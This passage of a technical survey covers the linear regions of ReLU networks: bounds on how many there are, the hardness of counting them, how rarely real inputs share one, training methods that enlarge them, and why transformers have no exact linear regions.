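$j_l$ is the number of neurons that are off in layer $l$. The sum covers every list of these numbers in which each $j_l$ is at most the smallest of $n_0$, $n_l$, and the numbers of neurons left on in the earlier layers. The outputs of a layer with only $k$ neurons on can vary in at most $k$ independent directions, which limits how finely all later layers can divide the region. For a network with two input dimensions and three layers of four neurons, every $j_l$ runs from 0 to 2 and the bound is $11^3 = 1{,}331$. The true maximum for that network is somewhere between 176 and 1,331, well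 below the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible strings.

For networks with a single input and at least three neurons in every layer, Serra and colleagues show that the maximum number of regions is exactly the product of $n_l + 1$ over the layers. Three layers of four neurons can therefore have 125 regions, compared with 80 from the original folding construction. A similar improvement applies to networks with more inputs when each layer has at least $3n_0$ neurons. For ten layers of ten neurons, it raises the lower bound on the maximum from 214 trillion to 5.7 quadrillion.

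The upper bound also shows that a narrow early layer limits how many regions later layers can create. If the first layer has a single neuron, all later neurons depend only on its output, so their boundaries in the input space are parallel. The table gives the bound for different ways to divide 22 neurons between two layers when the input is a 784-pixel MNIST image.

| First layer | Second layer | Upper bound on regions |
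|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 254 |
| 11 | 11 | 2,449,868 |
| 20 | 2 | 4,194,281 |
| 22 | none | 4,194,304 |

The single layer has the higher count, which reverses the result for two inputs. Serra and colleagues prove that this always happens when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons and its layers are equally wide. One layer can then produce every on/off pattern. A deeper network can't, because when all the neurons in one layer are off, the later layers receive only zeros and have one possible pattern.

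### The average number of regions

A network that can have trillions of regions won't necessarily have that many after ordinary training. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights don't destroy the regions of a folded network, since each region has positive volume. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing that many regions, though it may be tiny.

Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number for random weights and biases. For a network with $N$ neurons and any large enough cube in the input space,

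$$\frac{\text{average number of regions that meet the cube}}{\text{volume of the cube}} \le \frac{(TN)^{n_0}}{n_0!} \quad \text{if } N \ge n_0,$$

and the right side becomes $2^N$ if $N \le n_0$. The number of layers does not appear.

The theorem requires the weights to have a continuous distribution, and the biases to have one even when the weights are known. It also requires fixed upper bounds on the average steepness of every neuron's pre-activation at every input and on the probability density of the biases. The second bound prevents the biases from clustering at particular values, and the two bounds together determine the constant $T$. The weights must also be separate parameters, which excludes convolutional networks because they use the same weights at many positions in an image. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks but hadn't checked the details.

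The bound is easiest to understand with one input, where we can plot a neuron's weighted sum, without its bias, as a graph. The neuron switches wherever the graph crosses a horizontal line whose height depends on the bias. The graph is likely to cross a randomly placed line many times only if it goes up and down many times over a wide range of heights. The expected number of crossings is at most the highest density of the bias multiplied by the total distance the graph travels up and down. If the graph's steepness is limited, each neuron therefore adds a limited number of boundaries per unit of length on average, whichever layer it is in. With more inputs, the same reasoning leads to $N^{n_0}$.

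Folding avoids this limit by making the graph steeper. In the example with two neurons per layer, the slope doubles with every layer after the first, so no fixed bound on the slope holds for all depths. A network could also create many crossings with gentle slopes, but only if its biases were at just the right heights.

For standard random initialization, Hanin and Rolnick show that the steepness stays limited as long as the layers are wide relative to the network's depth. Training could increase the steepness, and the theorem doesn't quantify that increase, so they measured what happens in practice.

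In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space changed little over 20 passes through the data. Each slice was a plane through the origin and two training images. The counts started near $N^2/2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, which gives 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. They fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

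MNIST might be too easy to need many regions, so they also gave some of the images random labels, which the network could fit only by memorizing them. Along lines through the origin and an image, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had close to one region per neuron, or about 96. More random labels raised the count slightly. Serra and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of $33^3 = 35{,}937$ for such a line. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) divides exact counts along lines by the same product to measure how much of its capacity a network uses.

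In another test, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network of the same size to memorize random labels for points in a plane. The number of regions started near the expected $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ and rose by no more than a small factor, even when they varied the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. The same network could have at least 34.7 million regions if its weights were chosen to fold the input space. When there were too many points to memorize, training failed without producing a large number of regions.

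These networks are small, but more recent counts fit the same picture. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, list every region of a trained network inside a box where each input lies between $-1$ and $1$. They conclude that adding layers greatly increases the number of regions. In that comparison, though, they kept the width of the layers fixed, so the deeper networks also had more neurons. Among their results are three networks with 64 neurons each, for which depth has no consistent effect:

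| Inputs | One layer of 64 | Two layers of 32 | Four layers of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,800 | 12,442 | 10,524 |
| 4 | 188,312 | 256,653 | 163,502 |

Some of these differences may reflect the random starting weights. All of them are minor compared with the at least 1.36 billion regions that folding allows in the four-layer network with three inputs.

Wei and colleagues found that the number of regions grew during training on a two-input task. Between 100 and 5,000 passes through the data, it rose from 3,796 to 7,026 in one of their networks. In a version with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, it rose from 5,658 to 21,263. This is more growth than Hanin and Rolnick saw in their MNIST slices, but still less than a factor of four.

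### Why "surprisingly few" is still too many

Hanin and Rolnick's title calls the number of patterns surprisingly small, meaning small compared with the maximum for deep networks. Their bound still has the number of inputs in the exponent, and all the measurements above were made along lines, on planes, or in networks with up to four inputs.

Suppose a single layer of 100 neurons takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, we can choose any 100 pre-activation values and solve for an input that produces them. Every on/off string therefore occurs, and the layer has $2^{100}$ regions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. Pixels can't take arbitrary values, so some of these regions contain no valid image, but we have no reason to think that the remaining regions are few enough to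 list.

With 10,000 neurons in that layer, the hyperplane formula gives roughly $10^{1{,}192}$ regions. Spreading the neurons over more layers wouldn't make the regions possible to list, because Hanin and Rolnick expect a random deep network to have about as many regions on average as a network with one layer.

### Counting without listing

For one layer in general position, an evaluator can use the hyperplane formula to count the regions without visiting them all. But Stargalla and colleagues prove that no fast method can count the regions of every network, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

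Counting regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check whether any proposed solution is correct. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

The difficulty comes from hyperplanes that are not in general position. Take three input coordinates and the neurons $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_3)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_3)$. Three planes in general position would make eight regions, but these make only six, one for each way to order three numbers. The two missing patterns would each require an impossible cycle, such as $x_1 > x_2 > x_3 \ge x_1$. In larger networks of this kind, each neuron compares two coordinates, and counting regions means counting the combinations of comparison outcomes that contain no such cycle, which is a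 known #P-hard problem about graphs.

It is much easier to find out whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. Under the four definitions that depend only on the function, it has more than one unless the whole network is affine. To check this, a program can group the neurons that share a hyperplane and test whether the bends in each group cancel, as they do in $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$. This takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

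With two hidden layers, the question becomes NP-hard for those four definitions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in it. (For activation regions the answer remains easy, because there is more than one whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.)

The proof turns a logic problem called SAT into a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a given formula. Each assignment corresponds to a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube. Stargalla and colleagues build a network whose output is zero except in a small box around each corner that satisfies the formula. If no corner does, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one region; otherwise it has several. A fast way to tell one region from several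 would therefore solve SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Testing can reveal little about a function's regions, as the same network shows. If the formula has 50 variables and one satisfying assignment, the inputs with nonzero output fill less than $10^{-70}$ of the cube's volume, so an evaluator who tests random inputs would almost certainly see only zeros.

Approximating the count is also hard. For three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues modify the construction so that the network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least $2^n + 1$ regions if it does. Reliably estimating the count to within a factor smaller than $2^n + 1$ would distinguish the two cases, so doing so is NP-hard. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers. Neither result covers activation regions, and it is not known whether a fast approximation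 exists for networks with one hidden layer.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) estimate the number of activation patterns by repeatedly removing about half of them at random. Each step picks a random set of neurons and keeps only the patterns in which an even number of them are on, or only those in which an odd number are. If some pattern usually remains after $r$ steps, the network probably has at least $2^r$ patterns. They report that this is much faster than exact counting and gives results of a similar order of magnitude. The method gives a lower bound with a known probability of error, but not a list of regions to check.

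Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Stargalla and colleagues show that activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions can all be counted in polynomial space, meaning an amount of memory limited by a fixed power of the network's size. For the first two, a program can go through all $2^N$ strings, use linear programs to test whether each has a region, and store only the current string and a running total. Affine regions are harder to count because several patterns can share a map, and the program can't store every map it has found. Instead, it goes through every possible list of coefficients up to a certain size and checks whether the network uses it. This would take impractically long, but it needs only polynomial space. For convex regions, Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite counting procedure exists.

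### Programs that list regions

Practical programs avoid trying all $2^N$ strings by ruling out impossible ones early. In the six-neuron network from the first section, neurons 2 and 3 can't both be on. A program that sets neurons one at a time can detect this after three neurons and discard 16 of the 64 strings before reaching the second layer. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) uses such a search, solving a linear program at each step to check that some input still satisfies all the conditions. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) applies a similar search to networks where some connections bypass a layer.

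Other methods, such as Xu and colleagues' traversal method and a newer one by Gaines and Bi, start in one region and cross its boundaries into the neighboring ones. AffineLens also works this way, one layer at a time. Before dividing a region, it uses linear programs to find which of the next layer's boundaries pass through that region. It can ignore the other boundaries because the neurons that define them keep the same state throughout the region.

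This search finds every region of positive volume. Inside each region from the previous layer, the new boundaries are flat, and a straight line between any two of the new regions crosses them one at a time, after a slight shift if two crossings coincide. The line therefore gives a chain of neighbors from one region to the other, and the program eventually follows every such chain. Sampling random inputs and recording their patterns, by contrast, can easily miss small regions.

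The largest counts Wei and colleagues tabulate are 2,149,855 regions for five inputs and one layer of 64 neurons, and 2,294,901 for four inputs and four layers of 32. For image classifiers, they count only the regions in two-dimensional slices. They acknowledge that the growing number of regions and the repeated linear programs may prevent the method from scaling to very large networks or many inputs. For $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, the number of linear programs grows like $L\,n^{n_0 L + 1}$ in the worst case.

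Serra and colleagues handled all 784 pixels of MNIST images, but only in networks with 22 hidden neurons. They described each network by a set of linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, and had an optimization solver find every valid combination of their values. The time depended heavily on how the neurons were arranged. Networks with 19 neurons in the first layer and three in the second took about 450,000 times as long as networks with one in the first and 21 in the second.

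These programs have thus listed up to roughly a few million regions, for networks with either few inputs or few neurons. Faster computers would not raise this limit much. When inputs outnumber neurons, as in the MNIST example, each neuron added to a single layer doubles the number of regions, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more neurons.

### What a large count rules out

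An evaluator can't certify a realistic network by checking every region, or build a table of verdicts for them. But finding the region that contains a particular input takes only one run of the network, and proving a property within that region requires solving only a few linear programs, however many other regions exist.

A property can be easy to prove for all regions together even when there are many of them. The network $\max(0, x_1) + \dots + \max(0, x_{100})$ has $2^{100}$ regions, each with a different affine map, but its output is never negative because no term is negative. Verifiers that reason about many regions at once rely on less obvious facts of this kind. A network with few regions can still be hard to check, as in the SAT construction, where the hard part is determining whether there is more than one region.

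We also can't infer much about the size of the regions from their number. Suppose the $2^{100}$ regions of the 100-neuron layer divided the space of valid images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, into equal volumes. Each would have the volume of a 784-dimensional cube with sides of 0.92, almost the full range. For the layer with $10^{1{,}192}$ regions, the sides would still be about 0.03, or roughly eight of a pixel's 256 brightness levels. Real regions are far from cubes, and they can be very narrow in some directions, since Lee and colleagues measured tiny distances from MNIST images to their nearest boundaries. But in 784 dimensions, a network can have this many regions and still have some large enough to hold many images, so the count alone doesn't show whether two real inputs ever share one.

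## Whether two real inputs ever share a region

How far a test result extends depends more on how real inputs are distributed among regions than on how many regions there are. If all the photographs a classifier will ever receive fell into 1,000 regions, an evaluator could certify those 1,000 and ignore the rest. If each photograph is in its own region, a certificate for a tested photograph covers slightly altered copies of it, but perhaps no other real photograph. The image classifiers that researchers have measured are close to the second case.

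### One image per region

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured sharing with a "redundancy ratio". If $n$ images fall into $m$ activation regions, the ratio is

$$\frac{n - m}{n}.$$

A ratio of zero means that every image has its own region. A shared region holds at least two images, so the fraction of images in shared regions is at most twice the ratio.

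The ratio was almost zero for all the convolutional networks they trained, five on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, including VGG and ResNet models with 18 to 34 layers. They then trained hundreds of smaller, fully connected networks to find out what the ratio depends on.

The ratio was much lower in wider networks. With one hidden layer of three neurons, the ratio on MNIST had to be nearly 1, because three neurons allow at most eight patterns for 60,000 training images. It fell to almost zero as the layer widened toward 100 neurons. On CIFAR-10, networks with five hidden layers of 10 neurons each had a ratio of only about 0.1 on training images and 0.04 on test images, and wider networks had ratios close to zero.

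The ratio also fell with longer training and with more training images. Weight decay, batch normalization and gradient clipping had smaller effects. But on MNIST the ratio was almost zero before any training, so a network doesn't have to learn anything to put the images in different regions.

The 10,000 MNIST test images also fell in 10,000 different regions when Lee and colleagues ran them through an ordinary four-layer network. This count holds for linear regions as well as activation regions, so no two of the images went through the same affine map. The experiment compares test images only with each other, but we can treat any one of them as new and the other 9,999 as already tested. The new image's region then contains no tested image.

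Huchette and colleagues list two other studies that found that training examples lie in separate regions when the network is expressive enough, the one by Sattelberg and colleagues and a 2021 study by Trimmel and colleagues.

Sharing is more common in small networks with few inputs, such as the diabetes and iris classifiers described earlier.

Inputs also share patterns more often if we compare patterns at one late layer instead of across the whole network. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using a network with five hidden layers of 40 neurons each. The first layer's pattern alone separated almost all the images, but later layers had progressively higher redundancy ratios. Craighero and colleagues also found fewer distinct patterns in later layers, according to a summary by Huchette and colleagues. This helps explain why partial patterns at a late layer can cover so many real inputs.

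Images of the same class tend to have similar patterns even when they don't share a full one. He and colleagues classified MNIST test images by the labels of the training images with the nearest patterns in their convolutional networks, with 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy. This method is a good statistical predictor, but it doesn't prove anything about a new image.

### Why sharing is so rare

Activation regions are convex, so two images share one only if the line segment between them crosses no boundary. If even one neuron is on for one image and off for the other, the images are in different regions.

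A layer of random neurons without biases shows how quickly this becomes likely. If the weights come from a normal distribution, each neuron's boundary is a hyperplane through the origin with a random orientation. It separates two images with probability $\theta / 180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The probability that none of $N$ neurons separates them is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{180°}\right)^N.$$

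With 50 neurons, two images 60° apart have about a 1.6 in a billion chance of sharing a region. Two images 20° apart have about a one in 360 chance with 50 neurons, but less than one in $10^{25}$ with 500. These small probabilities explain why an untrained network can already give almost every image its own pattern. Computer scientists use random hyperplanes in the same way to build hash codes, short strings of bits that distinguish items in a large collection.

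Training changes the weights, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to trained networks. Some neurons may also be useless for separating real inputs. In a 2019 study by Kumar and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a large share of the neurons in a trained network were always on or always off across the training set. The remaining neurons can still be enough to separate nearly every pair of inputs.

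*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the argument about boundaries per unit of length to inputs of any dimension. The corresponding quantity is the total area of the boundaries per unit of volume. In a randomly initialized network, its average is proportional to the number of neurons.

If the area of the boundaries per unit of volume is proportional to $N$, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least some constant divided by $N$. This is because the points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundaries form a layer about $2\varepsilon$ thick, which can't fill most of the space until $\varepsilon$ is around $1/N$.

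On MNIST, the measured average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for three layers of 64 neurons. The distances for individual inputs varied over many orders of magnitude, so many inputs were much closer to a boundary than the average.

A region can extend far beyond its nearest boundary, so He and colleagues measured its length along a random direction instead. This length was shorter in wider networks, which fits the redundancy ratios.

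The two studies seem to disagree about inputs that don't look like data. Hanin and Rolnick found similar distances to the nearest boundary for training images, test images and random points. He and colleagues studied trained networks that put nearly every real image in its own region, and found that more than 80% of random points were redundant. They concluded that regions are smaller near the data than far from it.

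The results may differ because the researchers chose their points differently. He et al. drew them uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. In 784 dimensions, almost all such points have a length close to 1, whereas a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9. With such small inputs, the biases can determine most neurons' states, which puts many points in the same region. Hanin and Rolnick's random points matched real images in the mean and variance of each pixel. Their result suggests that an input doesn't have to look like a digit to lie in a small region.

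### How region sizes change during training

Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance to the nearest boundary rose quickly at the start of training and then fell more slowly. They speculate that the network first learns general patterns, which requires few boundaries, and then memorizes individual examples. The changes were small, and training lasted only about 20 passes through the data.

Studies of longer training disagree on whether regions near the data shrink or grow. He et al. trained MNIST networks for up to 2,000 epochs and concluded that these regions shrink. Huchette et al. cite a 2020 study by Zhu et al. in which boundaries moved away from the training data.

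Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data fell fairly suddenly, long after the network had fit its training set. At the same time, small adversarial changes to the inputs became less likely to alter the network's predictions. The remaining region boundaries became concentrated near the places where the predicted class changes.

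To study this drop, Patel and Montúfar define a network's "local complexity". They add a little random noise to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly, then calculate the average density of boundaries at each input and average the result over the data. If $z_j$ is neuron $j$'s pre-activation and $\phi_\sigma$ is the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the local complexity is approximately

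$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|\nabla z_j(\mathbf{x})\|_2 \; \phi_\sigma(z_j(\mathbf{x})) \,\big],$$

counting only neurons that can affect the output at $\mathbf{x}$. A neuron contributes most when its pre-activation is steep and close to zero. If its pre-activation is three standard deviations from zero, it contributes only about a ninetieth as much as it would at zero.

Researchers trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, its local complexity dropped and its robustness to adversarial changes increased. The network started with weights twice the usual size, and the researchers report more complicated behavior in other settings, so the drop may not occur in all ordinary training.

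Smaller weights make pre-activations less steep, which reduces the sum above. Patel and Montúfar prove a bound on local complexity in terms of the size of the weights, and find that networks trained with more weight decay usually have lower local complexity. They do not fully explain how local complexity changes during training.

Even a large drop in density may not make two inputs share a region. In the random layer of 500 neurons, if we halve each neuron's chance of separating two images 20° apart, the images' chance of sharing a region is still less than one in a trillion.

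In reinforcement learning, a network receives a sequence of related inputs, which makes it more plausible that two of them share a region. Huchette and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Cohan and colleagues, training increased the number of region changes between consecutive states by 50%. Patel and Montúfar say the same study found that the density of regions decreased. Both could be true if the trained agent moves farther, crossing more boundaries in total but fewer per unit of distance.

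According to Huchette and colleagues, Craighero and colleagues found that networks often classified inputs from larger regions correctly and inputs from smaller regions incorrectly. If this holds widely, single-region certificates tend to cover less space around the inputs a network misclassifies.

### Training for larger regions

Small regions are partly a result of how people train networks. Huchette and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and Wu in which different training techniques produced similar accuracy but regions with very different shapes. Engineers can therefore try to make regions larger.

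Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each training example:

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_B(\mathbf{x})}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_D(\mathbf{x})}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $d_B$ is the distance to the nearest region boundary, and $d_D$ is the distance at which the region's affine map would change to a wrong class. If the example is already misclassified, $d_D$ is negative. Each term is zero once its distance reaches the target $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$. Pushing away only the nearest boundary would be slow, so the loss averages over many nearby boundaries at first and over fewer as training continues.

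The table compares their convolutional networks with and without this penalty. The last two columns give a proven upper limit on the share of test images that the network would get wrong if an adversary could move each one by the stated Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Test error with penalty | Distance | Ordinary proven limit | Proven limit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
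| MNIST | 0.85% | 2.57% | 0.3 | 100% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.32% | 12.85% | 0.3 | 100% | 35.3% |
| German traffic signs | 6.78% | 14.22% | 0.2 | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.31% | 40.92% | 0.1 | 100% | 57.1% |

The proven limits improved greatly, but errors on unaltered images roughly doubled for traffic signs and rose by more than 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks lost less accuracy. Test error even fell, from 12.27% to 11.15%, for one with a single hidden layer trained on traffic signs.

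Croce and colleagues also tested whether the term for region boundaries matters, since the class term alone might produce robustness. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer had an average certified radius of 0.35 when trained with only the class term and 0.69 when trained with both. Adding the region-boundary term raised test error from 0.93% to 1.51%.

They computed these radii with a method that works across many regions, so the radii don't measure region size. The convolutional networks' regions remained small. At most 0.09% of test images had a class change close enough for the region's own map to give the exact distance to it. In the fully connected traffic-sign network, this share rose from 1.12% to 99.97%.

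Larger regions also make verification faster, even if no two images share one, because fewer neurons can switch on or off within a given distance of an input. For an ordinary MNIST network, a complete verifier took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and settled about 1% of them. With the penalty, it settled at least 99.3% in 35 to 79 minutes.

Lee and colleagues measured sharing directly. They first considered rewarding the network for the radius of the largest ball around each training input, but that objective depends on a single neuron at a time and is hard to optimize. They replaced it with a penalty averaged over all $N$ neurons,

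$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_j \Big[ \|\nabla z_j(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + C \max\big(0,\ 1 - |z_j(\mathbf{x})|\big) \Big].$$

The first part of the penalty makes each pre-activation less steep, and the second pushes its value at least 1 away from zero. Both changes move the neuron's boundary away from the input. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and $C$ sets the strength of its second part. The table gives the results on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

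| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing test images | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| Penalty with $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 |
| Penalty with $C = 1$ | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

With $C = 0.25$, the median radius grew about fifteenfold at the same accuracy, but at most 28 images shared a region. Images that shared a region always had the same label. With $C = 1$, between 1,478 and 2,954 images shared a region, so at least 70% were still the only image in their region. In this network, some 1s and 7s were in the same region.

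A ball with a radius of 0.4345 would be too small to contain another person's handwritten digit, because changing one pixel from black to white already moves an image by a distance of 1, and two people's digits differ by much more than one pixel. When two of these images share a region, the region must therefore extend far beyond the ball in some directions. Comparing activation patterns reveals this sharing, which an evaluator who used only the radius would miss.

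Lee and colleagues made the method feasible on larger inputs by estimating the gradients from a random sample of input coordinates. On MNIST, training steps then took a little over twice as long as ordinary ones. On color photographs, where they estimated the stability of gradients by sampling, the penalty reduced the median change in the gradient between nearby points by only about 6%, with no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence that large networks can have much larger regions, and it doesn't show whether any two photographs shared a region.

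### Forcing a chosen set into one region

*mPOLICE* lets an engineer choose, when training a network, which inputs share a region. The engineer specifies a convex set by its corners, and the method makes each neuron keep the same sign at every corner.

This is enough to put the whole set in one activation region, because the corners then share a pattern and regions are convex. The region therefore contains every weighted average of the corners, and these averages make up the set.

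During training, *mPOLICE* periodically chooses a sign for each neuron on each set, for example by a majority vote among the set's corners. It then solves a small optimization problem at each layer to find the smallest change in weights and biases that produces those signs. Each pair of sets must differ in the sign of at least one neuron. Otherwise they would lie in the same region, and because regions are convex, the network would also be affine on everything between them.

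Changing only the biases can't always produce the required signs. Suppose a neuron computes $wx + b$ with $w > 0$, and we want it on for inputs from 0 to 1 and off from 2 to 3. The first condition requires $b \ge 0$ and the second requires $b \le -3w$, so no bias satisfies both. The method therefore changes the weights too.

The published tests used only one or two input variables. They included classifying points on two spirals with a layer of 32 neurons, fitting two-dimensional surfaces, and approximating $\sin x$. In the sine test, the output had to be constant on one interval and at most $-0.5$ on another. A penalty during training enforced these requirements at the ends of the intervals, reducing the measured violation from 0.026 to 0.0008. The network was exactly affine on each interval, but it met the requirements only to within a small error. Outside the intervals, its mean squared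 error rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. Enforcement took 23% of the training time.

Images would be much harder because of the number of corners. If every pixel of an MNIST image can vary independently within a range, the allowed images form a box with $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$. Some other sets are manageable. For example, limiting the total change across all pixels gives a shape with only 1,568 corners.

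An engineer could also use a few hundred real images as the corners, which would force all of them to share a region. The guarantee would then cover only weighted averages of those images. A new image with even one pixel brighter than in all the chosen ones would fall outside the guarantee and might be in a different region. The network would also have to apply a single affine map to all the chosen images, which may be too simple to classify them well.

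## Why transformers lack exact linear regions, and what can be recovered

The proofs in earlier sections work because every part of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply, divide and exponentiate, so a typical transformer is not affine on any region of the input space. An evaluator can recover exact regions by idealizing the model, or compute an exact matrix for one prompt at a time. For the real model on a whole set of inputs, the best available results are bounds, which so far exist only for small models.

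### The parts that are not piecewise linear

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector called its embedding. The vectors pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and an MLP then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last block, the unembedding layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

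Matrix multiplications and additions cause no trouble. The activation function in the MLP usually does. As Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, note, GPT models use a smooth function called GELU and Llama models use one called SwiGLU. The simplest function of this family is Swish:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

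ReLU multiplies a pre-activation by 0 or 1, whereas Swish multiplies it by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1. GELU does the same with a slightly different curve. SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one pre-activation by a second pre-activation.

Normalization layers such as LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. An affine map with that property must be constant.

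Attention combines several nonlinear steps. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query $\mathbf{q}$ with the key $\mathbf{k}_j$ of every token it can attend to, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values $\mathbf{v}_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j \mathbf{v}_j,$$

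where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. With two tokens, the weight on the first is $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, the same S-shaped curve as in Swish. The score is itself a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. The last step multiplies weights by values, so it would produce a quadratic function even if the weights were affine.

### Affine somewhere means affine everywhere

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic. So are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules to prove that a whole transformer is real-analytic in its input embeddings and weights. The proof assumes a real-analytic activation function such as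 GELU, and a normalization step that adds a small positive constant before dividing, so it never divides by zero.

Suppose such a transformer $f$ equals an affine map $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ on some open set of inputs, however small. The difference $f(\mathbf{x}) - (W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$ is also real-analytic, and it is zero on that set. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. An open set has volume, so the difference is zero everywhere and $f$ is affine on the whole input space.

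Normalizing a model's final vector keeps its output within fixed limits. An affine function that stays within fixed limits over the whole space is constant, so the model can't be affine everywhere unless its output is the same for every input. A useful transformer made of these parts therefore has no linear regions.

No interval of Swish's graph is exactly straight, because its curvature is zero only at two points, near $x = -2.4$ and $x = 2.4$. Far from zero, however, the graph is nearly straight. Swish differs from $x$ by 0.00045 at $x = 10$ and by about 0.00000004 at $x = 20$, a difference that a 32-bit calculation rounds away. An evaluator could use these nearly straight stretches in a proof, but only with a bound on the error from treating them as straight.

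All inputs share one region in a weaker sense, because the model computes a single real-analytic function on all of them, but this doesn't help to prove anything. Linear regions were useful because a linear program could find the worst case on each one, and a linear program needs an affine function.

### ReLU layers alone are not enough

Replacing a transformer's smooth activations with ReLU removes only one obstacle to exact linear regions. Within an area where no ReLU switches on or off, the model is still real-analytic, so it is affine either on the whole area or on no open part of it. Softmax, normalization and the products in attention normally prevent it from being affine on the whole area. The boundaries between areas are also curved, because each pre-activation after the first attention step is a nonlinear function of the input.

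The exception is a prompt with a single token, which can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so attention becomes a matrix multiplication. Ma and Wolfinger prove that in this case a transformer with piecewise linear activations divides its input space into linear regions. Their formula omits normalization, which would make the function curved again.

Prompts raise another difficulty, which would remain even if a transformer had linear regions. A vocabulary is finite, so each token has one of finitely many embeddings, and the possible prompts of a given length are isolated points. Prompts of different lengths lie in different spaces, because each extra token adds a vector of coordinates.

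For any two different prompts of the same length, some affine map gives the model's exact output on both, whatever the model does in between. So the claim that two inputs "go through the same map" is informative only if the map comes from the model's own computation or also gives the model's output on other inputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in the kind of transformer they study, two different prompts have probability zero of ending with the same final vector at the last token, given random initial weights and ordinary gradient descent. They also found no such collision in billions of comparisons on six language models. The theorem implies that, in almost all such transformers, different prompts can't reach a late layer with identical vectors and be treated alike from then on, as mirror-image inputs are in a folded ReLU network. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding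 weights or activations to a few levels could create collisions.

### Hard attention and power diagrams

One way to get regions back is to replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. Softmax approaches hard attention when the scores are divided by a temperature $\tau$ and $\tau$ goes to zero. Su and Liu (2026) work out the geometry in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*.

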